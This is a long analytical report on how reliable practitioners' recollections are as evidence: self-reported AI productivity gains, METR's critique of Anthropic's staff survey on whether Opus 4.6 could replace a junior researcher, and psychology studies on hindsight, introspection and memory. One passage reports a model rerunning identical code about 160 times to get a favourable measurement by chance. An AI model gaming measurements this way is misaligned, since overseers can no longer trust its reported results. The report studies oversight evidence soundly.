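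A developer may remember that a task took two hours with AI. To say how much faster that was, they must also imagine how long the task would have taken without AI. Their answer sounds like a report of experience, but it is partly imagined. Klein's elicitors asked fire commanders for similar counterfactuals with "what if" questions.

AI also changes which tasks people do, so the question has more than one correct answer. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends eight hours a day writing four documents and four pieces of code, each taking an hour. If AI halves the time for code and the engineer still spends four hours on each activity, they produce four documents and eight pieces of code.

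- The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%.
- The new day's work would once have taken twelve hours instead of eight, a gain of 50%.

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show that the gain in value lies between the two under simplifying assumptions. The difference can be much larger. Suppose a researcher spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a website that would have taken 120 hours without AI, and does everything else at the old speed. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the researcher can truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast, even if the website hardly matters. METR suspects that the staff Anthropic surveys about AI answer this way.

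In February 2026, METR tried using a language model, instead of the developers themselves, to estimate how long work would have taken without AI. The model read 5,305 records of work that seven METR staff had done with Claude Code, a coding agent, and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed. This put the time savings at between 1.5 and 13 times, depending on the person. Several of the seven also gave their own estimates at the end of the day, all lower than the model's. The staff did not necessarily underestimate their gains, because the model's figures were also guesses about a time nobody had observed. METR had checked the model against only 34 human estimates, and the model's were usually higher.

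### Measurements from later in 2026

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) avoids the problem of refusal by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5, and gave them all eight hours to make the same program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. They could not choose the task, so they could not hold back tasks that suited AI. But the pilot covered only one task, and because it had no group without AI, it measures the gain from a better model rather than the whole effect of AI.

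Work records offer another way to avoid relying on memory. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million recorded events, such as code changes and meetings, from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, checking caused the delay, because reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A developer who correctly reports writing code faster could therefore still give a manager the wrong idea of how much more the firm will produce.

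Anthropic gave METR access to internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. This estimate measures the models' progress, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory of time saved. Outsiders can't fully check it, though, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

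## An AI company's staff survey used as safety evidence

METR's doubts about self-reported productivity also matter for AI companies' safety decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could replace a junior AI researcher. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR reviewed the evidence that spring and agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but disagreed that the survey supported it.

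### Why Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. One capability threshold was a model's ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. A company with such a model might speed up AI research so much that its methods for assessing risk could no longer keep up.

Anthropic had designed automated tests that a model below the threshold should fail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Opus 4.6, shows that the model passed most of them. In one test, the model has to speed up a piece of code. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times as fast, and Opus 4.6 made it 427 times as fast with the help of experimental tools. The model scored 0.612 on a set of small research projects, where only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out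 that it had reached the threshold. It fell short on a few tasks, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, but Anthropic decided that the tests could no longer determine whether the model had reached the threshold.

Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on the staff who used Claude most. This time it also recruited from general research channels and maintenance roles, because the heaviest users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

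### Sixteen answers and five conversations

The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that runs a model and manages its work). The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Eleven people chose that answer. Three said replacement was likely with the improvements, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five. Several of them had given other answers that seemed to contradict this one, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. After the conversations, Anthropic concluded that each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

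Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month and covering all its models, gives the result in part of one table row. The row states that none of the participants believed that the model "meets the threshold as defined", but omits the five initial answers, which appear only in the system card. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". It had sounded less sure in the system card, where it described a "gray zone" in which the distance to the threshold was unclear.

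A mistake would have done less harm than this suggests, because Anthropic had already promised to take some of the precautions that crossing the threshold would require. It was preparing a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, regardless of the survey's results. But the "very low" rating depended heavily on the sixteen answers.

### METR's objections

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of the five conversations and other unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* grades each fault as minor, significant or critical, and METR found none critical. The last column of the table matches the survey's faults to steps in elicitation protocols.

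| Fault | METR's grade | Step that could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered every chance below 50% | Significant | Asking each person for a probability |
| Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant | Scoring them on seed questions |
| The summary counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Publishing a full record of the answers |
| The title and wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor | Using neutral questions |
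| Only people who gave high answers got a follow-up | Minor | Giving everyone the same second round |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor | Choosing a panel that covers the question |
| The summary left out the word "modest" | Minor | Printing the exact question |

The survey's biggest flaw was its answer options. If all sixteen people had privately put the chance of replacing a junior researcher at 40%, they would all have ticked the lowest box, and Anthropic could have published the same summary. Catastrophe would be less likely than that, because much else would also have to go wrong. But Anthropic was using the answers to argue that a risk was very low, and the lowest box covered both 40% and 1%. METR suggests adding an option such as "Very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

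The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safeguards. Staff were told at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level "out or in", and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR doesn't object to stating the purpose, but thinks the wording may have nudged people towards low answers. The same question could have been worded without the hint, for example as "How likely is it that Opus 4.6 could do this job by May?"

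METR worries that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form, though the summaries it saw gave it no reason to think this had happened. Another problem is that Anthropic contacted only the five. If they misread the question, some of the other eleven may have too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold, so the follow-up could have corrected mistakes in only one direction.

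Surveyors can apply the same consistency check to every respondent. In its 2026 survey of technical workers, METR found that about 3% of respondents gave answers odd enough to justify removing them. Under the IDEA protocol, all sixteen people would have seen each other's reasons and then answered again in private. If the five had still lowered their answers, the change would have been much more convincing.

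Anthropic later told METR that one of the five never directly answered the key question, even in the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. That may be right, but then fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one person's view is unknown. METR treats the published version as a miscount.

Anthropic surveyed sixteen staff, more than the four to eight experts O'Hagan recommends for an elicitation panel. Experts on such a panel all judge the same quantity, whereas Anthropic asked each person about their own area of work. Someone who said that Opus 4.6 could already replace a junior colleague may have been right about their area, and the answers of fifteen people in other areas could not show otherwise. Sixteen is also a small sample of staff opinion. If 17% of the technical staff thought replacement likely, a random sample of sixteen would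 include none of them about 5% of the time (0.83¹⁶).

METR bases its doubts about calibration on its developer trial. It especially doubts that people can judge how much a model they have hardly used would improve with better tools. The survey question was a three-month forecast, so Anthropic could have used it as a seed question for the next survey if it had first settled what would count as a drop-in replacement.

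### Why METR still agreed

METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report. The unpublished material, which included examples of the model's mistakes, brought METR closer to Anthropic's view but did not convince it. METR accepted the rating because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody credibly reported, in the months of public use that followed, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

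Anthropic could not have known about those months when it released the model. METR's agreement shows that the conclusion held up, but it doesn't make the survey a good reason for reaching that conclusion in February.

METR also had two objections that a better survey would not have answered. One is that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing every researcher. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. The other is that Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early warning of automation in other fields, such as weapons research, without explaining why. METR thinks this is probably true but wants evidence, such as a comparison of how AI performs against experts in each field.

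METR published two versions of its review in May 2026. In the second, METR assumed that Anthropic would acknowledge the missing answer and restore the word "modest", so it dropped those two objections. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it did not remove any text. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed a veto. METR would like future reviews not to be subject to a veto.

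### Reported productivity, from 50% to fourfold

Anthropic has also asked its staff how much more productive Claude makes them. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It published the results that December (Anthropic, 2025, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*). The later figures come from the Opus 4.6 survey and from a poll described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

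| Survey | Respondents | Reported gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, recalling a year earlier | 132 | 20% on average |
| August 2025, at the time | 132 | 50% on average |
| Early 2026, Opus 4.6 | 16 | 100% median, 152% mean |
| March 2026, Mythos Preview | 130 | About four times the output (median) |

The models improved greatly over this period, so a rise is plausible. Its size is harder to judge because the samples and questions changed from one survey to the next. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the 2025 questionnaire, also offered answers in bands, such as "I get 0-20% more done in the same time", so the averages look more precise than the answers behind them.

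Anthropic compares the gain staff reported in 2025 with its records, which show that engineers merged 67% more code changes per day after the company adopted Claude Code. This increase is some evidence of a real gain, but a count of code changes doesn't measure their value. Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done, including useful extras such as dashboards. Some reported spending much more time on tasks with Claude, often because they had to clean up its code.

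Anthropic cites METR's finding that developers overestimated their gains, but argues that its staff may have avoided the problem by not delegating the kinds of work that slowed those developers down. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it would require measuring how long tasks took, which Anthropic's study did not do.

### What "four times" means

Mythos Preview was a more capable model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports a survey of its technical staff, which may be the March poll. The geometric mean of their estimated productivity gains was about four times.

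By then Anthropic had changed the threshold. As *Autonomy Threat Models* summarizes it, a model now crosses the threshold by replacing a whole set of research staff at a competitive cost, or by dramatically speeding up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic argued that a fourfold productivity gain would less than double the pace, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

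Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both the figure and the calculation. Redwood, a non-profit that works on AI safety, objects that Anthropic never defined "productivity". The number could mean any of these:

- Having everyone work four times as fast at everything, without AI, would be equally useful.
- Having four times as many similar staff, without AI, would be equally useful.
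- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
- AI does three-quarters of the work, by some measure such as lines of code.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that, by the supervising engineer's estimate, would have taken a person four years. As with the researcher's website in the earlier example, all four years count when estimating how long the same work would have taken without AI, but they are little help in estimating how much faster the company's main research is moving.

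Redwood prefers the meaning in which everyone works faster at everything, and guesses that the true figure is about 1.55 times. If it came to believe four times, it would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four. It calculates the effect on progress in two steps. Research speed is

R = L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is how many times faster people work and C is how many times more computing power they have for experiments. Redwood attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so the overall pace is ⅔R + ⅓. With L = 4 and C unchanged, R is about 2.1 and progress is about 1.75 times as fast. With Redwood's own guess of 1.55, it would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

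Redwood is unsure of the exponent on L and considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The result of its formula depends a lot on which value is used.

| Exponent on L | Pace of progress if L = 4 | L needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 |

A true fourfold gain would cross Anthropic's threshold at the highest exponent. Even at the lowest exponent, doubling would take far less than the fortyfold gain that Anthropic's estimate implies. Anthropic may have used a different model of progress or definition of productivity, and Redwood asks the company to publish its reasoning or let outsiders check it.

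*When AI builds itself* answers part of the criticism. The 130 respondents compared their output when using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude much of the work that people do only because AI makes it easy. Anthropic also says the true gain was probably somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition. It refers readers to the Claude Opus 4.7 system card for the method.

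Redwood would rather survey people who have thought hard about these definitions than a representative sample of staff, and would like an outside organisation to run the survey. Choosing these specialists makes sense when the question is hard to understand. But they may also share opinions about where AI is heading, so an elicitor would do well to ask other staff for facts about their work and have the specialists convert those facts into a single figure.

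### From staff votes to one official's judgement

Anthropic asked 18 staff the same replacement question about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its scaffolding. In total, five of 18 thought replacement was at least as likely as not, compared with five of 16 in the first answers about Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview did better on Anthropic's research tests. The answer options and respondents may have differed, but a survey that can't detect such an improvement is a poor way to tell when a model crosses a threshold.

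Anthropic did not follow up with any respondents this time. It wrote that it suspected clarifying conversations would lower the numbers, as they had in the previous survey. An elicitor who expects corrections to go in one direction has even more reason to follow up with every respondent.

Anthropic based its decision mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how they worked, and gave the survey less weight. It concedes that the basis for this judgement is hard to show to outsiders, so it published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model ran about 160 further experiments after finishing an optimisation task, mostly repeating identical code to try to get a favourable measurement by chance. Outsiders can assess an example like this, which they can't do with a survey response. However, Anthropic found the examples by searching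 reports of problems, so they don't show how often the model fails.

Anthropic also checked some recollections against the record. In the first weeks of internal use, several people claimed that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than it had first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it checked only positive claims, so it would not have found contributions that people had overlooked.

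In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was still well below its human engineers at AI research, and reported that METR's outside tests were consistent with this. By August, according to a news story on Webull about that month's Risk Report, Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast, and had lost some confidence in this judgement as its tests saturated. It raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" to "low". The report also discussed an unreleased "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

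Staff can judge whether a model can replace a junior colleague more easily than whether research is moving twice as fast as it would without AI. They can give the model a junior colleague's task and see whether it fails, but they have no Anthropic without AI to compare against, so outside review matters more. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at Anthropic, could request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

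## When practitioners' reflections count as evidence about the future

METR's review gave Anthropic's staff survey an outside check, which several of the earlier elicitations never had. The table compares all eight.

| Case | Whose experience | Record made at the time | Who led the elicitation | How answers became findings | What the result could be checked against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire commanders | 26 fire officers | Incident reports for some fires | Klein's research team | Analysts sorted 156 decisions into categories | A few physical facts, but no record of the officers' thoughts |
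| Intelligence Rising | Three facilitators | Forms for 17 of 43 games | A co-author who had not run the games | The facilitators clustered their own notes | Nothing |
| RAND's AI crises | Officials and analysts playing officials | A notetaker's notes on every session | RAND staff | Analysts compared the sessions | Nothing |
| Structured analogies | Specialists in conflict, forecasting and other fields | None that anyone consulted | The method's inventors | Each expert's closest analogy supplied a forecast | Real decisions in eight disputes |
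| Ransomware | Nine cybersecurity experts | None | SaferAI, with superforecasters | A simulation drew on each expert equally | Nothing yet |
| Defence engineers | 20 engineers and other specialists | Other countries' aircraft losses | The study's organisers | Average of their distributions, with and without weights | 14 seed questions |
| Software developers | 16 developers | Logged times and screen recordings | METR | Average of each developer's overall answer | Measured times |
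| Anthropic's staff | 16 employees | Some examples of the model's mistakes | Anthropic | A count, revised after talks with five people | METR's tests and months of public use |

Only the disputes, the seed questions and the developers' tasks had known answers, and experienced people judging on their own did badly on all three. Questions about AI races and crises are much larger, and nobody can score the answers yet, so it would be strange to trust those answers more.

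Good records didn't guarantee a good check, either. RAND has notes on every session but no real AI crisis to compare them with. In most of the eight cases, the people who ran the elicitation also had a stake in its results.

An analyst who can't check a practitioner's final claim can still examine the steps that led to it. Psychologists have tested most of these steps separately, but often on students and with trivial material, so their numerical results may not apply exactly to practitioners.

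### Memories that drift towards the outcome

Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students in Israel to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the trips, they asked the students, without having warned them, to recall their estimates or reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then said which events they thought had happened.

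For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had. The share was 67% when the researchers asked after about two weeks and 84% when they asked after three to six months. The bias was weaker and less consistent for events they believed had not happened.

Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical memory for each kind of event. In percentages,

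remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability, if the student thought the event had happened

remembered probability = 7 + 0.63 × original probability, if not.

A student who had originally given an event a 50% chance would typically remember saying about 73% if the event seemed to have happened, and about 39% if it seemed not to have. Ordinary forgetting would make both memories less accurate, but it wouldn't push them in opposite directions.

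The Intelligence Rising facilitators had to do something similar when Saeri asked how their views had changed, in some cases over four years and without any record of their initial views. Hindsight bias would make them underestimate how much real events had surprised them. However, the designers say AI progressed faster than they had expected. That recollection goes against the bias, which makes it more believable.

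Knowing how something ended also changes which earlier events seem important. In an experiment from *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff ran six tests of this kind, using four events with four possible outcomes each. In all 24 comparisons, telling students that an outcome had happened raised the probability they gave it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

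The students also rated how much each fact in the account mattered, on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses scored 5.8 among students who believed the British had won and 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they had never heard the outcome, but they still overestimated how much they would have known.

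A facilitator who explains why a game ended in war is in the same position as those students, because a different ending would have made different early moves look decisive. The Intelligence Rising forms don't fully solve this problem, because facilitators filled them in after each game. RAND's notetaker wrote before knowing the outcome.

Attempts to replicate the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an index of replications, lists one success, from 2021, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The successful replication had 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect of 0.6 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review, mentions more than 800 papers that discuss the bias and cites studies of labour disputes, terrorist attacks and medical diagnoses. The bias is probably real, but an analyst can't assume it will be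 equally strong in every panel.

### The reasons people give for what they did

Practitioners also explain events, including their own decisions. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, tested how well people can do this. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

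Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. When someone was stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said the hint had helped. Maier gave some people a useless hint before the swinging cord, and all of them credited the useless hint.

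People can also say something influenced them when it had no measurable effect. Students read a passage from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no measurable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the version without the description predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain their reactions using general ideas about what would affect someone, which outsiders share.

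They admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. They also think people can explain their own behaviour correctly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. But the participants in these studies explained their own behaviour within minutes, while a game facilitator who explains why a team attacked is explaining other people's behaviour months or years later.

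A facilitator's report that the runner-up attacked is more trustworthy than a report that the runner-up felt justified. An elicitor could also use the crib study's test and ask people who have never seen the game to guess why teams attack. If their guesses match the facilitators' explanations, the facilitators may be drawing little on their experience.

Some experts' explanations clearly come from experience. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a unit for newborns who could spot dangerous infections before blood tests did, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about specific cases and pieced together the signs they were using. Some of these signs had not appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital.

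The signs that contradicted general medical knowledge must have come from the nurses' experience on the job. The researchers learned of these signs by asking about particular infants, much as Klein's elicitors asked about particular fires.

### What discussion does to memory

Elicitation protocols usually ask for private answers before discussion, and research on eyewitnesses supports that order. In *Memory conformity*, Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) showed the members of each pair different videos of the same event, each containing details the other lacked. Some pairs then discussed what they had seen. The researchers later tested everyone individually, and 71% of those who had talked reported something they could have learned only from their partner.

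Objecting to someone else's account seems to protect a person's own memory. In *Online misinformation can distort witnesses’ memories*, Kękuś, Szpitalak and colleagues (2024) showed the partners in each of 36 pairs different versions of a film about a thieving electrician, who wore a red cap in one version and a black cap in the other. When one partner described a detail from their own version and the other didn't object, the silent partner usually got that detail wrong on a later individual test, while those who objected usually got it right. People with a clearer memory are also more likely to object, so this doesn't prove that objecting preserves a memory. Either way, when nobody objects in a group discussion, it would be a mistake to count each participant as a separate witness.

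Discussion can also make recall more accurate. In *Recounting a Common Experience*, Vredeveldt and van Koppen (2018) interviewed 75 pairs of strangers three times about a 70-second film. In the second interview, pairs who answered together made fewer errors than people who answered alone. Pairs who naturally built on each other's remarks also remembered more, but instructing other pairs to do so had no effect. Vredeveldt and van Koppen recommend interviewing witnesses separately first and then together.

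The Intelligence Rising facilitators had compared notes for years before Saeri questioned them. To get independent memories, he would have had to question each of them straight after each game.

People can also forget that a discussion changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 study by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, who used a questionnaire to record high school students' opinions about busing children to racially integrate schools. One or two weeks later, they put students in groups of three who agreed with one another, and added a fourth student they had secretly prepared to argue the opposite side. Most supporters of busing ended up opposing it. Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original opinions, and warned that they would check the answers against the first questionnaire. On average, the former supporters remembered having opposed busing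 from the start. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered their opinions accurately.

Anthropic set aside five employees' high answers after follow-up conversations. People who change their minds in a conversation may sincerely report that they always held the new view, so what they say afterwards can't establish what they originally meant. Written reasons collected before the conversations would have been better evidence.

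### When experience produces skill

A practitioner can remember events accurately and still draw the wrong lesson from them. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about when experts' intuitions deserve trust, because Klein had spent his career studying experts' successes and Kahneman had spent much of his studying their errors. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that some observable signs reliably indicate what will happen, and the person must have had a good chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

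The table applies these conditions to fire commanders, game facilitators and AI researchers. Only the assessment of firefighting comes from Kahneman and Klein.

| Judgement | Regular environment? | Quick, clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| A fire commander judges whether a floor will collapse | Fairly | Yes, often within minutes |
| A facilitator predicts a team's next move | Fairly, while the rules stay the same | Yes, within the session |
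| A facilitator predicts what a real government will do in an AI race | Unknown | No |
| An AI researcher judges whether a model can do a familiar task | Fairly, though models change every few months | Yes, by trying it |
| An AI researcher judges how much AI is speeding up the whole field | Unknown | No, because nobody sees the same year without AI |

The same person can meet both conditions for one task and neither for another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. They mention auditors who judge accounts well but may be much worse at spotting fraud. Fire commanders' expertise also has limits, for instance when the heat shielding of a skyscraper's structure is unexpectedly damaged.

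A facilitator who has run 20 games has probably become good at predicting the game. But that experience wouldn't reveal a mistaken belief about governments, because the facilitator never gets to check predictions against what real governments do. The METR developers had a similar problem, because they never saw the same task done without AI.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He tested his suspicions by feeling each patient's tongue, but didn't wash his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself. The extra checks that the Intelligence Rising facilitators placed on nationalising American companies carry a similar risk, because attempts that fail under those checks can seem to confirm the facilitators' reasons for adding them.

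Kahneman and Klein doubt that anybody can acquire skill at long-term forecasts of political events. They think large-scale history is too complex to predict, and they cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experienced specialists were no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Forecasting the course of an AI race over ten years seems to be a task of this kind. Forecasting the next three months may not be, and forecasters can at least learn from the result.

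An expert's confidence doesn't show which kind of judgement they are making. When Kahneman was in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, yet he felt just as certain about each new candidate. People tend to feel confident when their information fits together into a consistent story, even if there is little of it and much of it is repetitive. Dozens of games with the same rules could easily give an expert such a story.

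Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuitive judgements. A facilitator who reports that no team ever delayed deployment needs only a good memory or good notes, not a trained intuition.

### How much several witnesses are worth

Agreement among several experts is more convincing if they could not all have made the same mistake. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, their errors are typically the same size, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. Averaging their estimates is then as good as averaging the estimates of

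n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

people whose errors are unrelated. If three facilitators' errors correlate at 0.6, the result is 3/2.2, or about 1.4. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but the facilitators' shared history makes a small one unlikely.

The table shows the effect of larger panels. The panel sizes match those of the facilitator group, the Anthropic survey and the Delphi study of AI risks, and the correlations are only illustrative.

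| People | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.2 | Worth if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 16 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 272 | 272 | 4.9 | 1.7 |

If the errors of a panel's facilitators have an average correlation of r, the panel can't provide more information than 1/r facilitators with unrelated errors, however large it is. At a correlation of 0.6 the limit is about 1.7, so two people whose errors are unrelated provide more information than any number of facilitators with errors that correlated. An analyst with money for one more interview should therefore look for someone who ran a different game in another country, even if that person has less experience.

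Agreement among experts doesn't alone show whether their errors are correlated. They may agree because they share a mistake, or because the answer is obvious and they are all right. Seed questions can help distinguish these cases by showing whether the experts tend to err in the same direction. Weighting experts by their scores, as Cooke does, won't remove an error they all share.

The formula also assumes that everyone is judging the same thing. Most Intelligence Rising games had only one facilitator, so there is only one witness to what happened in each, and the correlation doesn't matter.

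### From the game to the world

Even a perfect record of a game leaves open what real governments would do. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether governments that fall behind in an AI race tend to attack the leader. If they do, the analyst might expect to see this pattern in a game with a probability of 0.9. If they don't, the rules could still produce it, because a team that is about to lose has little reason to hold back. Call that probability 0.8. If the analyst starts with even odds and then sees the pattern, the probability that real governments behave this way rises to

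0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%.

The evidence is weak because the analyst would have expected to see the pattern either way. More games under the same rules would help only if the analyst knew quite precisely how often the rules alone lead to attacks, and the estimate of 0.8 is a guess.

A pattern that the rules discourage would be much stronger evidence. No team delayed deploying its AI for safety reasons at that stage, but suppose several had, even though waiting could have made them lose the game. If the probability of seeing this were 0.6 if real companies would also be willing to wait and 0.1 if they wouldn't, an analyst who began at 50% would become 86% confident that real companies would wait.

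Faulty memory weakens the evidence further. Suppose a facilitator has a 95% chance of reporting a pattern that occurred and a 30% chance of reporting one that didn't. The probability that governments attack then falls only from 53% to 52%, but the probability that companies would wait falls from 86% to 65%. Good records are therefore most useful for games whose rules don't largely determine the result.

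Comparing games by different designers can show how much the design affects the results. In the early 1950s, RAND's mathematics and social science divisions competed to explain how nuclear weapons would affect war and politics, and created the first political-military simulations. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in these simulations, while the social scientists showed restraint. An elicitor who questioned only one group could have received an honest and accurate account of a clear pattern without learning that colleagues in the same organisation had found the opposite.

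Another way is to replay the game with one thing changed. In *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, Niblack and Kanter (1990) designed a game about superpower crises that they could record for later analysis and rerun with key variables changed. They note that traditional political-military games typically lack these features.

### What one game can show

In 1964, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones argued about the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games in drafts they exchanged through RAND's internal mail (*Crisis Games and RAND*, 2007). Levine thought the issues were still relevant 27 years later and republished the exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

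The economist Thomas Schelling defended the games by pointing out that nobody, however careful or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. Other players can do those things, and a facilitator who saw it happen can report it. This is a good argument for games, and the objections about samples and rules don't weaken it.

A single Robot Insurgency group, for example, warned about compromised phone and internet networks. Similarly, if one team in a game signs an agreement and then uses a legal loophole to get round it, a planner learns of a weakness to look for in real agreements.

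One example can refute a general claim. If someone says that informed people would never break a safety agreement, a single game in which they do disproves it, at least for people playing a game. To show that the same could happen in reality, somebody still has to check that the move was feasible and didn't depend on a generous ruling by the facilitator. A list of possible events doesn't show which deserve money and attention.

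An elicitor can look for such possibilities with a premortem, a method Klein developed. Team members describe their plan, imagine that it has failed disastrously, and spend two minutes writing down reasons for the failure. The person running the session then collects the reasons from each member in turn, starting with the team's leader. Kahneman and Klein cite research showing that people think of more criticisms when they treat an outcome as certain. People who believe something has happened are good at finding reasons for it, a habit that distorts memory but is useful in a premortem. A dozen facilitators could run one on an imagined AI treaty. Their reasons would be hypotheses to investigate, and the number of people who gave each one would not show how likely it was.

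Some political scientists see wargames as more than a source of ideas. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue that the games offer unique opportunities to study how people make decisions. Their argument is most persuasive for events that are rare or secret, where researchers have few real decisions to observe, and a crisis over advanced AI would probably be both.

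A critique in the national security publication Lawfare warns that a game's designers often also rule on the players' moves, so they can steer the result. In the worst case, they could steer it towards a conclusion the sponsor already wanted, such as the need for a particular programme. Nobody has shown that this happened in the AI games, but designers can also influence the result without meaning to.

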